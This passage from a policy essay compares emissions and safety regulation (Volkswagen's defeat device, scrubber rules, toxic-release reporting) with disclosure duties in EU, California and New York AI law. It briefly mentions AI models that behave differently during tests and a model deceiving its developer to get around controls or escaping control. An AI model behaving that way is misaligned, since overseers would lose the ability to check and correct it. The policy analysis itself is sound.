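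Volkswagen got around this duty by omission. In meetings with EPA and CARB, its employees described the company's diesel technology and emission controls in detail but did not say that the engine could not meet the limit without the cheating software. A long and mostly accurate description can reassure a regulator more than a short one, and the regulators at the meetings could not see what was missing.

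### Fiat Chrysler's undeclared software

In January 2017, after wider tests that followed the Volkswagen case, EPA and CARB accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to declare at least eight AECDs in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickup trucks. DieselNet's *US EPA, California ARB notify Fiat Chrysler of Clean Air Act violations* (2017) lists them. Several concerned exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. One switched the recirculation off at highway speed, and another did so during valve cleaning.

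Cleaning a valve might be a good reason to switch it off, and the agencies had not yet decided whether any of the software was a defeat device. They could act anyway, because failing to declare the software was already a violation. According to PBS, the EPA said a year of discussions had produced no suitable explanation for the omission.

EPA investigated further and had gone to court by May. Its *United States Files Complaint Against Fiat Chrysler Automobiles* describes two separate claims. The first was that the vehicles differed materially from those described in the applications, so no certificate covered them and the company could not legally sell them. The second was that at least one of the eight functions was a defeat device.

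Fiat Chrysler agreed in January 2019 to pay a civil penalty of $305 million, roughly $3,000 per vehicle, according to EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019). It also had to repair at least 85 per cent of the vehicles, declare every feature of the repair software that affects emissions, and keep the staff who test emissions separate from those who design the vehicles. An outside tester would measure new models on the road. EPA evidently did not think a more complete declaration would be enough.

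### What the declarations achieved

The duty to declare auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs) did not prevent concealment. Volkswagen hid its software for years, and EPA also accused the truck engine makers of failing to disclose how their engines ran in real conditions. In both car cases, the first sign of trouble came from exhaust measurements rather than applications.

Once a test had raised suspicion, the declarations became much more useful. An investigator who finds a function in the software can look for it in the application, and its absence is evidence against the company. To prove that the function is a defeat device, EPA has to show how it affects emissions in normal driving and rule out the exceptions. Truck engine makers could argue about what the rules prohibited and what EPA already knew, but both arguments are harder to make about a device that a company was required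 to list and didn't.

Concealment also exposed Volkswagen to criminal charges. The Justice Department says the Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly make a false material statement or omission. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to lying to EPA and hiding facts about its cheating, and to obstructing justice by destroying documents (Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*). Without a duty to describe the software, the company could more easily have claimed that it was never asked about it.

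Nobody knows how many devices engineers abandoned because they would have had to justify them. The best evidence that this requirement influenced their choices comes from the truck engines developed under the 1998 settlements. Most manufacturers planned to use cooled exhaust gas recirculation, with AECDs to deal with condensation and overheating. EPA discussed these devices with the manufacturers in advance, and in January 2001 it warned that the devices could undo much of the new engines' benefit. The manufacturers kept working on the devices, and by the spring of 2002 EPA no longer considered them a problem. EPA was supervising these companies unusually closely, however, and an ordinary application might get less attention.

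EPA's judgements about the justifications also led to new disputes. Caterpillar, which had chosen a different technology, asked the court to overturn EPA's approval of its competitors' AECDs. Caterpillar lost, but EPA had spent more than a year studying the devices and then had to defend its judgement against a company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

AI developers could make a similar declaration, listing each condition in which a safeguard weakens or switches off, and why. Under a rule like the one for changes to cars in production, the developer in the invented classifier example would have had to report that it loosened the blocking threshold in June and how this changed the blocking rate, which would have required running the test again. Such a declaration would help less with an AI model that behaves differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to, because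 developers can declare only what they know about.

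## How required methods become outdated

A rule that requires a particular method may stay in force long after engineers have found a better one, whereas a duty to list an engine's emission software also covers software written later. This persistence of outdated methods is called ossification, and it is the standard objection to prescriptive rules. Flexible rules ossify too, however, and most remedies leave someone less sure of what the law requires.

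### Why old methods survive

The simplest cause is that rules take a long time to change. American offshore regulations incorporate more than a hundred industry standards, and companies must follow each one as if the government had written it. When an industry body publishes a new edition of a standard, the edition named in the regulations stays binding until the regulator makes a new rule.

BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule from the American offshore safety regulator, updated the references to 40 standards. For synthetic mooring ropes, it replaced a 2001 edition with one from 2014. For tension-leg platforms, which float on taut vertical tethers, it replaced a 1997 edition with one from 2010. An old edition isn't necessarily wrong, and industry committees had reaffirmed the 2010 and 2014 editions since publishing them. But commenters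 listed more than 20 standards for which a newer or replacement version already existed. BSEE left those references unchanged because it had not proposed the newer versions, so the public had not had a chance to comment on them. This is a decent reason, because if the law adopted every new edition automatically, an industry association could change companies' legal duties without asking anyone else.

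Companies also invest in equipment that suits the old method. One of the new standards covers how companies calculate quantities of oil. It came out in July 2021, and commenters said the industry had taken more than 16 years to write it. For existing metering systems that could not yet comply, BSEE set a deadline of August 2031, at least 26 years after work on the standard began. Suppliers may have an even stronger interest in the old method. Montgomery and colleagues point out that a design standard guarantees a market for whoever sells the required technology.

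Even when the law allows alternatives, a company may be afraid to try one. Suppose a manufacturer can get approval for an accepted method in six months, or for a better method in two years. If each month of delay costs $200,000, the better method has to save more than $3.6 million to justify the extra 18 months. A competitor that copies the method after its approval avoids most of the delay, so every company has a reason to wait for another to go first. These figures are invented, but a two-year wait is realistic, as the small-aircraft case below shows.

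### Scrubbers on coal plants

Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, a new coal plant had to meet a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions, which it could do by burning low-sulphur coal. The 1977 amendments required most new coal plants to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, or 70 per cent if their emissions were low enough. This rule was performance-based on paper, but in practice it required plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust, because burning cleaner coal does not remove anything from the exhaust. Congress did this deliberately to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal.

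In 1990 Congress repealed the 90 per cent requirement and set up a market in emissions permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and a plant that emitted less than its permits allowed could sell the spare ones.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared innovation under the two systems. The study, which became a journal article in 2003, uses American patents for sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 to estimate how much engineers knew in each year. In the main version, a patent granted s years earlier counts with a weight of

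e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

The first factor shrinks as the idea becomes obsolete, and the second grows as the idea spreads. A new patent therefore starts with a weight of 0.22, peaks at 0.48 after four years and then fades. Popp added up the weighted patents and tested whether the total predicted the performance of 180 scrubbers, after allowing for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced. He did a similar analysis for operating costs.

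| Effect of one average patent, four years after its grant | Granted before 1990 | Granted from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sulphur dioxide removed | +0.0003 percentage points | +0.024 percentage points |
| Yearly operating cost of a scrubber | −$4,077 | −$6,445 |

The older patents made the required method cheaper to run, but their effect on removal was too small to distinguish from zero. Inventors were producing about 71 patents a year in the 1980s. Each saved $4,077, so one year's patents would cut a scrubber's average running cost of $3.05 million by nearly a tenth. After 1990, inventors produced slightly fewer patents a year, but each year's patents raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points.

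Of the 41 scrubbers that plants installed under the 1977 rule, 18 removed exactly 90 per cent of the pollution. Seven removed 95 per cent or more, letting at most half as much escape. Better scrubbers were therefore available, but most plants had no reason to buy one. In the 1990s, 19 of 26 new scrubbers reached 95 per cent.

Twenty-six scrubbers is a small sample, and the plants that bought them may have been unusual. Once utilities could switch to cheap low-sulphur coal, the plants that still chose scrubbers were probably those that would gain most from very effective equipment. The law also gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Popp did check whether the older inventions were slow to spread, by assuming that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years, and found that they still made almost no difference to removal.

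Earlier studies disagree about how much scrubbers improved. Popp cites Bellas (1998), who found no significant technological progress in scrubbers installed by 1992, which conflicts with the cost savings in the table. Carlson and colleagues (2000) attributed about 20 per cent of the change in the cost of cutting emissions between 1985 and 1995 to better technology. Both studies measured progress by the passage of time, whereas Popp used patent counts, which rise and fall. That may explain the disagreement, and Popp's measure is probably better for this question. But it counts all patents equally, including worthless ones.

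### Rewriting the rules for small aircraft

Part 23 of the American aviation regulations covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats. The FAA has historically reviewed it about every ten years, according to FAA (2011), but after reviews in 1974 and 1984 the next did not begin until 2008. By then the rules were based on outdated technology. A manufacturer with a new design often had to ask for a special condition, an exemption or a finding that the design was equally safe, and each of these took time.

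In 2013, Congress ordered the FAA to rewrite its airworthiness standards for small airplanes to make aircraft safer, lower regulatory costs and speed the adoption of new technology. The resulting rule, *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), replaced detailed design requirements with performance-based ones. For example, it replaced 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment with one that generally requires markings to be conspicuous and clear.

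The detail moved into "means of compliance", design standards that the FAA accepts as a way to meet a regulation. A manufacturer can propose its own standard, use the old Part 23 rules, or use a standard from ASTM International, a standards body whose committee for small aircraft includes manufacturers and regulators. The FAA expected the new system to bring safety technology to market sooner, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Overhauls General Aviation Airworthiness Standards* (2016).

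The first years went badly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed FAA staff and manufacturers for *Aviation Certification* (2020). The FAA accepted ASTM's 2017 standards in early 2018 but did not accept or reject another ASTM standard until September 2020, partly because it had moved the person coordinating the reviews to other work. ASTM published four updates in that time. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its means of compliance. Another had to produce ten times as much documentation as before because nobody had worked out which ASTM standards matched which regulations.

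Manufacturers still generally supported the change. One company said the new rules had let it seek approval for a vertical-takeoff aircraft sooner, and that without them it would have gone to another country first. The FAA had also approved electronic cockpit displays to replace vacuum-driven instruments, which fail more often.

The FAA has since fixed much of what GAO criticised. In 2022 it published a table linking each regulation to the relevant ASTM standards, and it has carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations. But as of November 2024 it had not finished working out how to measure the rewrite's effects. It was tracking the number of new standards and how long it took to accept them, but officials said that data on regulatory costs would be hard to obtain. The rewrite may well have made small aircraft safer and cheaper to approve, but the FAA cannot yet demonstrate either effect.

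### How flexible rules ossify

Methods moved out of a regulation can still become outdated if the regulator has to accept each one. Between early 2018 and September 2020, the 2017 ASTM standards were the safe choice because applicants needed individual approval to use a newer edition.

An accepted method can become the only one anybody uses. This had not happened with small aircraft by 2020, when FAA staff told GAO that more applicants were proposing their own methods. But officials expected fewer such proposals once newer ASTM standards were available. That would save everyone time but give the FAA less practice at judging unfamiliar methods. Some FAA staff and companies also still checked new designs against the old rules, in case a proposed method missed something important. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that even a design that departs from the old rules for a good reason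 will need more explaining.

Performance tests can become rigid in a similar way. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's complaint that EPA has added so many layers to its emissions tests that engine makers employ teams of engineers to understand them.

Management-based rules can also keep citing an old text. One example is SEMS, the standard that American offshore companies have had to follow since the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The rule from BOEMRE (2010), the offshore regulator at the time, cited the standard's third edition, which the American Petroleum Institute had published in May 2004. By early 2020 the institute had a fourth edition and was planning a training session on it, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *API issues updated offshore safety and environment standard*. The eCFR, the government's online code, shows that the regulations still cited the third edition in August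 2026, even after the large update in June.

American offshore companies must manage safety according to the third edition of a text, which was written six years before the disaster that led the government to make it compulsory. They can also adopt the fourth edition if they still comply with the third, but they may then have to maintain two sets of documents, and government auditors can enforce only the third edition.

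### What the remedies cost in certainty

An expiry date is the most drastic remedy. The rule lapses after a fixed period unless the regulator renews it, so an outdated rule can't stay in force through neglect. But companies have to invest without knowing what the law will be. Popp assumes that a scrubber lasts 30 years. If the rule requiring it had to be renewed every five years, the owner would face five renewal decisions before the scrubber wore out. A busy regulator might also miss the date and leave no rule in place.

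Companies lose much less certainty under scheduled review, because the old rule stays in force until the regulator changes it. For the same reason, little happens when the regulator skips a review. Part 23 was supposed to be reviewed every ten years, but it went 24 years between reviews. The Clean Air Act called for a review of the standards for new plants every four years, yet the 90 per cent requirement lasted until Congress repealed it. Every American president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to review their existing rules, but Montgomery and colleagues report that only one of 130 regulations in a Mercatus Center survey had a reasonably complete plan for review. A review is more likely to be useful if the regulator decides at the start what data it will need, which the FAA did not do for small aircraft.

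An equivalence clause keeps the required method but lets a company use another that works as well. Companies that stay with the required method still know that they comply, while a company that wants to use an alternative has to find one and prove that it is equivalent, without knowing whether the regulator will agree. The old Part 23 had such a procedure, and its slowness was one of the reasons for the rewrite. A deadline for the regulator's answer would help, although an overworked regulator might meet it by rejecting applications.

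Keeping methods in guidance, as the new Part 23 does, lets a regulator update them without rewriting the law. But it also makes companies depend more on the judgement of individual officials. Some FAA staff told GAO that the lack of instructions may have led them to treat applications inconsistently. The regulator also needs enough experts to keep the guidance current, or the list of accepted methods will become outdated just as a regulation would.

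This last remedy also creates a problem for outsiders. When Part 23 specified designs, a company that repaired or modified an aircraft could often work out from the regulations how the original manufacturer had complied. Now the manufacturer may have used its own method and kept it secret. FAA staff worried that repairers would not know whether a modification undermined the original approval, and that the FAA's own reviews of modifications would become harder. Senior officials replied, correctly, that means of compliance had always been proprietary, but outsiders had less need to see them when the regulations described the design.

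## What companies report when reporting is compulsory

When a regulation stops specifying methods, outsiders can no longer tell from it what a company does. A disclosure duty can restore some of that information, and its supporters often hope it will also improve companies' behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from American environmental law, because factories there have had to report their toxic releases since 1987. Most of the evidence is about companies that had to disclose their results, but some is about companies that had to write down their methods.

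### How a report can change behaviour

Coglianese and Nash write in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that compiling the required information can teach managers about their own company, and that publishing it can lead outsiders to pressure them.

Managers do not always look for such information on their own, because looking costs money. Suppose a study of a factory's solvent use costs $30,000 and has a one-in-four chance of finding a change that would save $100,000. The expected saving is only $25,000, so the company will not pay for the study. If the law requires the study, the company will probably make any profitable change it finds, because the $30,000 is already spent. It still loses $5,000 on average, so the law is worthwhile only if the public gains more than that from the reduced pollution.

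The two routes can work together. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, write that the first toxic release figures shocked some managers by showing their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters. Those companies set goals, trained staff and began monitoring their releases. Managers could have added up their own company's releases without any law, but they could not have known its rank until competitors had to publish theirs.

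### Whether reported releases really fell

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986. A factory that uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much it released into the air, water or soil, and EPA must publish the figures, according to GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. The TRI itself does not limit releases.

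Reported releases of some chemicals fell quickly. EPA asked more than 5,000 companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals between 1988 and 1995, and the companies beat that target by 1994 (Bui and Kapon, 2011, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*). But the Clean Air Act also regulates all 17, so publicity may explain little of the drop.

This is a problem for research on the TRI generally, since chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of all reported releases by weight. Researchers can try to exclude them, but Bui and Kapon found that the TRI's labels identified only two of the 17 priority chemicals as regulated. That may help explain why studies disagree. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong evidence that the TRI worked and two that found little or no effect. One of the studies that found little or no effect showed no change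 in total releases, but a change in the balance between releases on and off the factory site.

The figures companies report are often estimates. According to a National Academies report on chemical accounting, a factory can estimate its release of a chemical by subtracting the amount in its products from the amount it bought, without measuring any release. Suppose a factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of a chemical, estimates that 980,000 pounds end up in its products, and reports a release of 20,000 pounds. The next year it revises the estimate to 985,000 pounds and reports a release of 15,000. The reported release has fallen by a quarter, although nothing at the factory has changed. People call this a "paper" reduction, and it need not be dishonest, because the new estimate may be more accurate.

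De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that companies reported with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Some mismatch is expected because a monitor may also pick up the same chemical from traffic or from businesses too small to report. Still, a regulator that had seen only the reports would probably have been too optimistic about how much pollution had fallen.

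De Marchi and Hamilton also used a test based only on the first digit of each figure. In many sets of numbers that range widely in size, lower first digits are more common than higher ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures beginning with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow a similar pattern, the reported figures should too. A surplus of fives might mean that factories were guessing or rounding, but it would not show whether their true releases were higher or lower than reported.

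EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes simpler warning signs. The agency looks for factories that report the same quantities in several sections of the form for more than two years, or that give different figures to other EPA programmes. It also checks those that report large amounts of chemicals that evaporate easily but only small releases to the air. Errors can make a factory look worse as well as better. ProPublica prepared to investigate an apparent scandal over dangerous emissions in the TRI data, then discovered that it was not true. The alarming figures had been public on EPA's website without causing an outcry.

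Companies also seem to respond more when someone can check what they report. Some states charge TRI filing fees and fine companies that fail to report. Bui and Kapon found that these measures changed reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. A related working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, adds that better monitoring can raise reported releases as well as lower them. An increase may therefore mean only that companies are reporting more honestly.

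Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found larger improvements at big factories and at those close to their company's headquarters, which suggests that attention from senior managers matters. Factories belonging to publicly traded companies did worse than privately owned ones. If shareholder pressure were the main reason for improvement, one would expect the opposite.

### Reports to water customers

Drinking water violations are easier to study than toxic releases, because the law defines a violation, while the size of a release is often an estimate. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give their customers an annual report that lists any violations of health standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that larger utilities, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations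 by 30 to 44 per cent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the study found that severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 systems nationwide. The form of disclosure depends on how many people a system serves:

| People served | What the utility must do with its report |
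|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide it on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

The researchers matched systems above each threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Before the first reporting year, 1998, systems serving more than 500 people averaged 0.127 health-related violations a year. Their average then fell by 0.023, while the matched smaller systems' average rose by about 0.016. The difference of 0.039 is a reduction of about 31 per cent from the original rate, and the full statistical model gives around 33 per cent. The reduction lasted at least four years, until the data end. Mailing the report or posting it online may have reduced violations further, but the evidence is weaker.

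Baker and colleagues doubt that customers caused the improvement. People cannot switch to another water company, and even on a generous estimate they drink only about 3 per cent of the water they use at home. The effect also did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, though it might have if utilities were responding to complaints. The researchers think utilities most likely improved by learning how to prevent violations, but they had no data on what happened inside each utility.

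A weakness of this explanation is that the smallest systems also had to produce a report, so the comparison shows the effect of publishing a report more than the effect of compiling one. Perhaps managers take more care over a document that will appear in the local newspaper, even if hardly anyone reads it. Small utilities may also have put little effort into a report that nobody was likely to request.

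Utilities could also have reduced their reported violations without making their water safer. They test their own water, and researchers in Massachusetts had earlier found some of them choosing samples in ways that avoided detecting a violation. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper records for more than 46,000 systems. Adding more disinfectant kills microbes but leaves chemicals that may cause cancer, so a utility could also reduce one type of violation by risking another. Baker and colleagues were able to test for this second practice and found no sign of it.

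Both studies measure what happened when utilities had to tell customers about violations. They are good evidence for disclosing results, but they do not show whether telling customers how utilities treat their water would have had any effect.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Pollution-prevention laws come closer to method disclosure. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 followed a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. Campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals, so industry negotiated a planning law instead.

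Under the act, a company must analyse how toxic chemicals enter and move through its factory and write a plan to use less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the law's criteria. The company reports on its planning to the state, but it can keep the plan itself confidential and does not have to carry it out. Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in the 14 states with planning laws to factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 factories. Those that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash put the difference in reductions at nearly 60,000 pounds, relative to similar factories not covered by the laws.

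These results suggest that a company may change its behaviour even if the public never sees its plan. But Bennear measured releases with the TRI, so reductions that existed only on paper could account for some of the difference. A company can also escape a planning law by cutting its use of a chemical to just below the threshold, which may do little to reduce the overall risk. Some companies may have treated planning as a formality.

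The effect of planning is also hard to separate from the effects of other state programmes. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced average releases by 11 to 15 per cent. The programmes they studied included technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and fines, but not the duty to plan. If states that required planning also gave more advice, some of the effect Bennear found may have come from the advice.

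Even if planning did reduce releases, an AI law that required developers to describe their mitigations might not have the same effect. Massachusetts requires companies to look for alternatives to their current practices, whereas a developer could fully describe an existing classifier without considering whether a better one was available.

### Finding out which methods work

Since 1991 the TRI has also required factories to disclose some of their methods. A factory that starts a project to reduce pollution at its source must report the type of project and the chemicals it covers. Factories had reported 370,000 projects by 2012, such as replacing solvents with water-based cleaners or fitting alarms to stop tanks overflowing.

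Ranson, Cox and colleagues used these reports in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* to find out which kinds of project worked. They compared a factory's releases of each targeted chemical with its releases of other chemicals, and then with releases of the same chemical from other factories in the industry. Suppose a factory's releases of a targeted chemical fall by 20 per cent in a year when its other releases fall by 8 per cent. Using the first comparison, the researchers would attribute roughly 12 points of the fall to the project and the rest to whatever affected the whole factory, such as lower production.

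On average, a project reduced releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but the researchers detected none from better inventory control. They estimate that all the projects since 1991 together prevented between 5 and 14 billion pounds of releases.

The study does not show that reporting a project made factories more likely to start one. It also relies on the factories' own release figures, and a manager who has just paid for a project may overestimate its results. But researchers could compare the methods only because factories reported more than their releases. Software safety researchers have long lacked records of this kind.

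Other companies can also learn from such information. Bui and Kapon found that state programmes reduced releases further when their information spread to other states. The information spread mainly between factories in the same industry, not between neighbours. Those programmes existed partly to teach companies better methods, so information in a form filed with a regulator might spread less. Coglianese and Nash describe an argument by Andrew King, a business professor, that environmental groups want good practices to spread through an industry, while the company that developed them usually wants to keep them from competitors.

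### Fixed lists and open questions

Ranson and colleagues could compare so many projects because the TRI form sorts them into standard types. These types, such as "Modified equipment, layout, or piping," are too general to help an engineer copy a project.

In 2020 the SEC took the opposite approach to what listed companies must tell investors about their workforce. The old rule required companies to report their number of employees. The new one also requires a description of the company's "human capital resources", if material to understanding the business, including any measures the company focuses on in managing its staff. The SEC declined to require specific figures such as staff turnover. One company can therefore report turnover while another reports spending on training, so an investor cannot tell which treats its staff better. If the companies are candid, the investor may learn what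 their managers pay attention to.

Even when a rule is worded openly, companies may echo the regulator's guidance, as they did with the SEC's guidance on cyber risk. Open wording also lets a company leave out an awkward figure without anyone noticing, whereas an empty box on a form is easy to see. A filed list makes omissions easier to find too, and regulators relied on this when they compared Fiat Chrysler's engine software with the list it had submitted.

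The same form can include both fixed and open questions. Every AI developer that cites a test of any safeguard could give the test's date and the version of the safeguard tested, and readers could compare those answers across companies. The developer could then explain in an open answer why it chose that safeguard, since a fixed list of questions could easily miss the reason.

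## What AI laws require developers to say about mitigations

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers open-ended questions about AI mitigations. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to state a model's release date and the languages it supports, but lets them describe their approach to mitigations in their own words. EU law is more specific about methods, but developers give most of the answers to the regulator rather than the public.

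The EU and Californian duties are already in force. New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois's main duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Which developers the laws cover

The three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the initial training and any later training. For example, if a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the model is covered because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

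Most of the duties on mitigations apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the states' main penalty clauses name only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for making such a statement.

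The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, and it says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

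A computing threshold can become outdated just as a required method can. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the law may no longer cover it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

### The EU's technical documentation

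Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it. The Act's *Annex XI* (European Union, 2024) lists the minimum contents, including the training methods, the main design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the training data came from.

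This is method disclosure, and it covers the kind of assumptions that Boeing left in separate internal documents. Article 53 also requires providers to give information to companies that build on their models and to publish a summary of the training data, but neither is likely to reveal much about mitigations.

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI additionally requires the provider to describe in detail how it evaluated the model, including the results. Where applicable, the provider must also describe in detail its adversarial testing and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples. A developer that trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents would therefore have to explain how it did so.

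It is less clear whether the invented classifier from earlier counts as an adaptation of the main model. Because the classifier is separate from that model, a developer could argue that it does not. Annex XI also requires, where applicable, a description of how the system's software components fit together. That description would show that the classifier exists, but not necessarily that its training examples were all in English.

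Article 55 applies more clearly to the classifier. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. This is a management-based rule. It does not specify which mitigations to use or how to document them, and most providers use a separate code for that.

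### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, companies are expected to write two main documents. The first, the Framework, applies to the whole company. In it, the company explains how it assesses risks, which risk levels it distinguishes, and which mitigations it expects to need at each level.

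The second, the Model Report, covers a single model. The provider has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It also has to report its evaluations and describe its safety mitigations, including how they meet the Code's requirements and what their limitations are. The Model Report therefore combines argument disclosure with result disclosure and a good deal of method disclosure. It resembles an offshore safety case, except that the provider can release the model without the AI Office first accepting the report.

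The developer of the hypothetical classifier would have to list it in its Model Report. The developer should also report the English-only training data as a limitation, if anyone had noticed the problem. The report is less certain to mention the loosened threshold. The Code requires an update when a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model. Like Boeing with MCAS, a developer that sincerely considered the June change minor might not update the report.

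The AI Office receives both documents unredacted. Providers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### What the Commission can demand

Providers had to comply with these duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, it received information from providers and discussed their risk management with them. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

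The power to demand documents matters most for method disclosure because it goes beyond the list in Annex XI. Article 91 of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission could ask the developer of the hypothetical classifier whether it had changed the threshold since the test. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. EPA has a similar power over car makers.

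Asking developers for information helps only if the questions are good, and a company can evade even detailed ones, as Volkswagen did. If written answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office can also request access to source code.

The Commission began using these powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It asked about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in the answers, so outsiders may learn little from them.

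### California's framework and reports

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

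A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. One of the ten is applying mitigations. Others include:

- setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic
- reviewing whether mitigations are adequate before deploying a model
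- using outside parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations
- protecting unreleased models from theft
- managing risks from the developer's own use of its models.

The developer also has to follow its framework and review it every year.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outsiders' involvement, and any "other steps" the developer took under the framework.

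SB 53 requires some result disclosure, but only for the risk assessment. A developer could report that its model gives novices little help with biological weapons without reporting how often its classifier blocks harmful requests. The law does not require argument disclosure. The framework must describe how the company decides whether its mitigations are adequate, but neither the framework nor the transparency report has to explain why they were adequate for a particular model.

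Incident reports require even less detail. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services when it happened, why it qualifies and, in a "short and plain statement", what happened. The developer must also say whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not which mitigation failed. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

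Most near misses fall outside this duty. If someone gets past the classifier but harms nobody, that is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition generally requires actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Without reports of most near misses, California lacks an early sign of whether its rules are working.

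### New York's amendments

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the testing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also gave the state's attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol on request.

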